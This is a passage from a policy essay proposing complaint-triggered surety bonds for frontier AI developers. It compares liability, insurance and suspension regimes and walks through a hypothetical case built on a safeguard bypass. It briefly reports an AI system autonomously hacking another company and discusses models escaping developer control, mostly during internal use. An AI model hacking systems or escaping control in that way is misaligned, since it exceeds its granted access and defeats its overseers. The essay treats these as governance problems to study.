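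The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. If several frontier developers had contributed to an AI model, a victim could collect full damages from any of them. Developers could not use contracts to shift the cost to their customers.

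| Proposal | Trigger | Who pays for the harm | Sum | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bonds | A court award, a measurable event or industry-wide losses | Investors | $350 million to $500 million at first | Small next to the disasters it is meant for |
| AI risk bonds | An event the developer defines | Investors | Not specified | The developer can define the event narrowly |
| Compulsory insurance | Liability for specific catastrophes | A mutual or a pool of insurers | $2 billion or more per developer | Nobody sells this much coverage now |
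| Strict liability bill | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer | No limit in the summary | The summary mentions no duty to insure or post security |

All four proposals pay out after a disaster. A bond on complaint can use parts of them, including a price for coverage and a reason to reject money from the developer's own subsidiary. But none of them lets an outsider who sees a danger in a particular model put more of the developer's money at risk.

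### What insurers exclude

Insurers can now leave AI out of ordinary policies more easily. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, and the third excludes injuries and damage from products and finished work.

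Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, though few policies contain them so far. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect executives, professionals and benefit plan managers (Carrier Management, 2026). AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no plans to do so yet.

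Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI. The companies that develop it face a shortage of coverage instead. One Munich Re policy against errors by AI models has a limit of $50 million. The biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of coverage, but the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that that much coverage "just doesn’t exist on planet Earth".

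In AI Central's *The coverage gap*, an executive at the broker Aon says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. They are more afraid that a fault in one widely used model would cause thousands of claims at once. A surety would face the same problem if it guaranteed bonds for several developers whose models had similar flaws.

### Two complaint procedures without a bond

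In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was showing members of Congress a draft bill that would let a judge suspend a dangerous model. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

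The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal department or agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

This procedure would have given Anthropic most of what it lacked in June: a stated threshold, a neutral judge and one responsible department. But the thresholds are high and would benefit the company that wrote them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in the House. The draft also appears to let the judge only suspend the model or leave it alone. The judge could not act on a bypass that might help criminals do $300 million of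 damage.

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits went directly to court on November 12, 2026, asking a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about human extinction. They rely on California's law against unfair competition and say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the danger. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

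The suit shows that some people will complain on behalf of a scattered public without expecting damages. State officials will too. Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states sued the company in October over harm to ChatGPT's users. But the nonprofits want an order so broad that a judge may be unwilling to grant it even if some of their fears are reasonable. The judge would have to consider five companies and models that do not exist yet. A complaint about one danger in one model would be much easier to decide, and a bond would be a smaller step than a freeze.

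### The parts of the bond

A bond for frontier models could follow these rules. The numbers are suggestions, and a legislature would have to choose its own.

| Part | Rule | Closest earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The developer may release the model and keep offering it | Maine's law on going armed |
| Who may complain | Evaluators, employees, customers, researchers, competitors and public bodies; a public advocate may file for anyone else | Canadian police seeking a peace bond for a frightened person |
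| Showing | Sworn, repeatable evidence that gives reasonable cause to fear serious harm from this model | The Massachusetts surety law |
| Decision-maker | A federal judge, helped by government testers | Anthropic's draft bill |
| Interim conditions | A first ruling within 72 hours and a hearing within 14 days; the interim order lapses after 30 days | Rasser's proposed agency |
| Amount | Enough to make a breach unprofitable, up to $5 billion, guaranteed by someone other than the developer | Bonds that add outside money to a firm's own assets |
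| Counter-security | Competitors pledge the cost of the bond until the hearing; others usually pledge nothing | The 1999 convention on ship arrest |
| Forfeiture | A set sum for each kind of breach, and the whole bond for hiding evidence or causing a catastrophe | Pennsylvania's bonds for editors, as a mistake to avoid |
| Term | Until the repair passes a test, and at most six months without a new hearing | Nineteenth-century surety laws |

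A complainant should have to show less to get a bond than to get a suspension, because a bond lets the developer keep operating. A judge might require a reasonable fear of several deaths or $100 million in damage, without proof that the harm is imminent. The complainant should also have to show that the model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Anthropic's draft thresholds could remain the test for suspending a model. Fear of what a model might say about politics or religion should never be enough for a bond, since courts could treat such a bond as a prior restraint.

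The judge should base the amount on what the required precautions would cost the developer and how likely a breach is to be discovered. Suppose the precautions would cost $500 million, including lost business, and a breach has a 10% chance of coming to light. The developer then needs to have more than $5 billion at stake ($500 million ÷ 0.10) to prefer obeying. If inspectors would catch half of all breaches, anything over $1 billion is enough, so better inspection can replace much of the bond.

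Unlike the bonds that Pennsylvania demanded from editors, this one needs smaller penalties for smaller failures, such as $50 million for reporting a bypass late. The money should go first to victims and then to a fund for testing models, not to the department that brought the case.

A legislature could make every frontier developer post a bond instead, but it would then have to define in advance which work is dangerous. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts the same difficulty with compulsory insurance, because companies can design their work to fall just outside a definition, as Uber did with taxi rules. Under a bond on complaint, the judge considers a particular model and a particular danger, but developers know less about their obligations beforehand. Published minimum standards for developers' safety plans, which the advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes, would help both judges and developers.

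### The June order with a bond

If this procedure had existed in June 2026, Amazon would have had to file a sworn complaint describing how its researchers got past Fable's safeguards. A judge could then have let Anthropic see the evidence in private, so that its engineers could start fixing the safeguards.

Amazon competes with Anthropic, so it would have had to pledge the cost of the bond until the hearing. At 10% to 14% a year, a $5 billion bond costs $19 million to $27 million for two weeks. That is a small sum for Amazon, but it would have had to weigh the evidence before filing, and Anthropic could have recovered some money if the complaint failed.

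By the third day, the judge could have ordered Anthropic to block the technique, report attempts to use it, and refuse most requests to look for software flaws until government testers approved a fix. Anthropic's first fixes did not satisfy the testers, so these limits might have lasted for weeks. Programmers would have found Fable less useful, but everyone else could have kept using it.

The table compares Fable's outage of about 19 days with the price of a $5 billion bond. Surety bonds on AI models have no established price, so the table assumes that investors or a surety would charge the 10% to 14% a year that AI Frontiers gives for catastrophe bonds. The last column shows how much revenue Anthropic would have had to lose per day of the outage for the bond to be cheaper.

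| How long the bond lasts | Cost at 10% | Cost at 14% | Break-even revenue loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | $26 million | $36 million | $1.4 million to $1.9 million |
| 90 days | $123 million | $173 million | $6.5 million to $9.1 million |
| One year | $500 million | $700 million | $26 million to $37 million |

If Anthropic had lost, say, $20 million a day, the outage would have cost it $380 million, more than twice the price of a 90-day bond at the higher rate. But a one-year bond would have cost more than the outage, so the bond is much milder than a ban only if the judge ends it soon after the repair succeeds.

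The comparison leaves out some costs and savings. While the models were off, Anthropic saved on computing and some customers may have switched to its other models, but the outage also hurt customers. With a bond in place, the interim limits would still have cost Anthropic some business.

Anthropic also could not have sold a new catastrophe bond in three days. It would have needed a bank or a large investor to promise the guarantee in advance, and Amazon, one of its large investors, was the complainant. Shipowners have a similar arrangement with their insurers, which stand ready to send a letter of undertaking.

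### What the bond would not have fixed

A bond gives a developer a reason to act, but it does not stop a criminal who already knows how to get past the safeguards. If officials were right that a better bypass might soon unlock Fable's stronger abilities, even three days could have been too long to wait. The judge would need the power to suspend the model for a few days while testers checked the danger, so the developer would still face an outage.

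A bond also would not have addressed the government's separate fear that a company with ties to China could use Mythos. Export controls are better suited to that concern, because it was about a particular customer rather than a flaw in the model.

The Commerce Department could also have ignored the procedure and sent its letter anyway. Anthropic's draft bill deals with this by requiring the department to go to a judge and by barring other agencies from suspending models. Without a similar rule, the bond would add to developers' burden instead of replacing the ban. ARI wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases based on criteria it had not specified, so officials seem unlikely to give up this power voluntarily.

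### Harm beyond any fund

A $5 billion bond would cover only 0.5% of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, and no payment can compensate the dead. Suppose a $100 million precaution would cut the chance of such a disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million, but the developer's expected loss on the bond by only $2.5 million. Even a developer with another $100 billion to lose would save only $52.5 million in total, less than the precaution costs, so it would still skip the precaution.

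The bond works much better if the developer loses it for skipping the precaution, whether or not harm results, as with a surety of the peace. The developer then has a reason to comply if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 2% ($100 million ÷ $5 billion).

This reply holds only when somebody knows which precaution to require. For Fable's bypass, that precaution was a better filter. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, a judge has no useful condition to attach to the bond, and a developer willing to pay could continue an activity that nobody should permit. Officials should be able to refuse permission in that case.

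### Dangers that outsiders cannot see

Neighbors could not have known about Uber's missing safety plan, and they know even less about what happens inside an AI laboratory, so many of the most useful complaints would have to come from employees and evaluators. The law should protect employees who file complaints, give evaluators access to models and records, and make the developer forfeit the whole bond if it conceals a serious incident. A developer that has not yet posted a bond would have to pay a fine for concealment instead.

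Anyone entitled to see incident reports could also use them as evidence for a complaint. The European Commission expects developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that one purpose of such reports is to reduce the gap between what companies know and what the government knows.

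Internal use is the hardest case. Before releasing a model, a developer may use it for months to write code or build a successor. No customers are there to notice a problem, and employees may not complain because they fear for their jobs or own shares in the company. Outsiders may learn of the danger only after a model has broken out, as when an OpenAI system hacked another AI company on its own in July 2026.

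Evaluators who examine the developer as well as its products could catch some of this, but only if they visit regularly rather than wait for a complaint. The draft bill's periodic evaluations are a better starting point here than a bond. A developer should need approval of its containment before it starts using its most capable unreleased models.

### Complaints by rivals

AI companies already fight each other in court. Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, asked a federal judge to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. The judge refused in March 2025, and OpenAI then countersued Musk for unfair competition, according to ABC News' *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk in legal dispute over ChatGPT maker's business ambitions* (2025). That dispute was not about safety, but a company in Musk's position could use a safety complaint for the same purpose. Counter-security makes this more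 expensive, and the requirement for repeatable evidence lets a judge reject a weak complaint before the developer pays for a bond.

A rival could avoid the pledge by paying a nonprofit to complain. The judge could require complainants to disclose who funds them, but developers might use the same rule to harass real critics. OpenAI subpoenaed several small advocacy groups because it suspected competitors were behind them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The groups denied ties to Musk or Meta. Complainants should therefore disclose their funding only to the judge, who could order counter-security if a competitor was paying.

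A rival's complaint may also be right. Competitors have the staff and computing power to find flaws that a nonprofit would miss, so banning them from complaining would exclude some of the best warnings.

### Weights that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. If somebody complains a week later, the developer can post a bond but can't restore the safeguards in those copies. The threat of a complaint might make the developer more careful before release, but the bond can do little after that except compensate victims.

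The Future of Life Institute's bill handles this by making the developer liable for five years after release for catastrophes it could reasonably have foreseen. A $5 billion bond covering the same five years would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion at 10% to 14% a year, which would stop most developers from publishing weights. A court also could not easily enforce such a bond against a foreign developer with no assets in the country.

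Developers could announce a release 30 days ahead, so that people could test the model and complain before it comes out. Developers could still release models that nobody has good reason to fear without needing permission. But a month may be too short to find a rare danger, and weights can't be recalled once released. If a model might give substantial help with biological weapons, the developer should have to pass a published test before releasing the weights.

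### Rich developers and small ones

A very rich developer might treat the bond as an ordinary expense. If victims could already recover more than $5 billion from it through lawsuits, a bond for the same harm adds little deterrence. The bond would still secure quick payment, and a developer that broke a condition would lose the money without victims having to prove that the model caused their injuries. But the largest developers have more to fear from losing permission to offer a model, as the Cruise case suggested. A judge should be able to suspend a developer that keeps breaking its conditions.

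A start-up may be unable to pay $500 million to $700 million a year. If the judge lowers the bond to suit a small company, a dangerous model could stay online backed by little money. Basing the bond on the cost of the precautions reduces this problem. A small developer whose repair costs $10 million needs to post just over $20 million if inspectors would catch half of all breaches, and its surety might charge $2 million to $3 million a year. The company could still struggle to find a surety.

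### Which deployments suit a bond

A bond on complaint suits an AI deployment when outsiders can see the danger, the developer can fix it, and mistakes do no permanent harm. The table applies these tests to the main types of deployment.

| Deployment | Regime that fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, translation and similar office uses | Ordinary liability and insurance | Most errors are small, and the victim usually knows who made them |
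| Chatbots accused of encouraging self-harm | Bond on complaint | Families and state officials can document a pattern, and the developer can change the model |
| Agents that act on other people's computers | Bond on complaint, growing with the number of agents | Victims can often trace the damage, and the developer can limit what agents may do |
| Frontier models offered online, with a known bypass | Bond on complaint, with a power to suspend | The developer controls access and can add safeguards |
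| Published weights of models with dangerous abilities | Objective license based on published tests | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Models that could greatly help with mass killing or escape control, including in internal use | Discretionary license, with regular inspection and pooled insurance | The harm may exceed any fund, and outsiders may get no warning |

The last row is the least settled. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, both once backed licensing in testimony to the US Senate, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). A developer cannot know which row its model belongs in until somebody tests it, so every frontier model would need a short test before release. Most could then go ahead without a license. If later evidence showed that a model was more dangerous than it had seemed in testing, a complaint could lead to a bond or, in the worst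 cases, to a suspension while officials decided whether the model needed a license.
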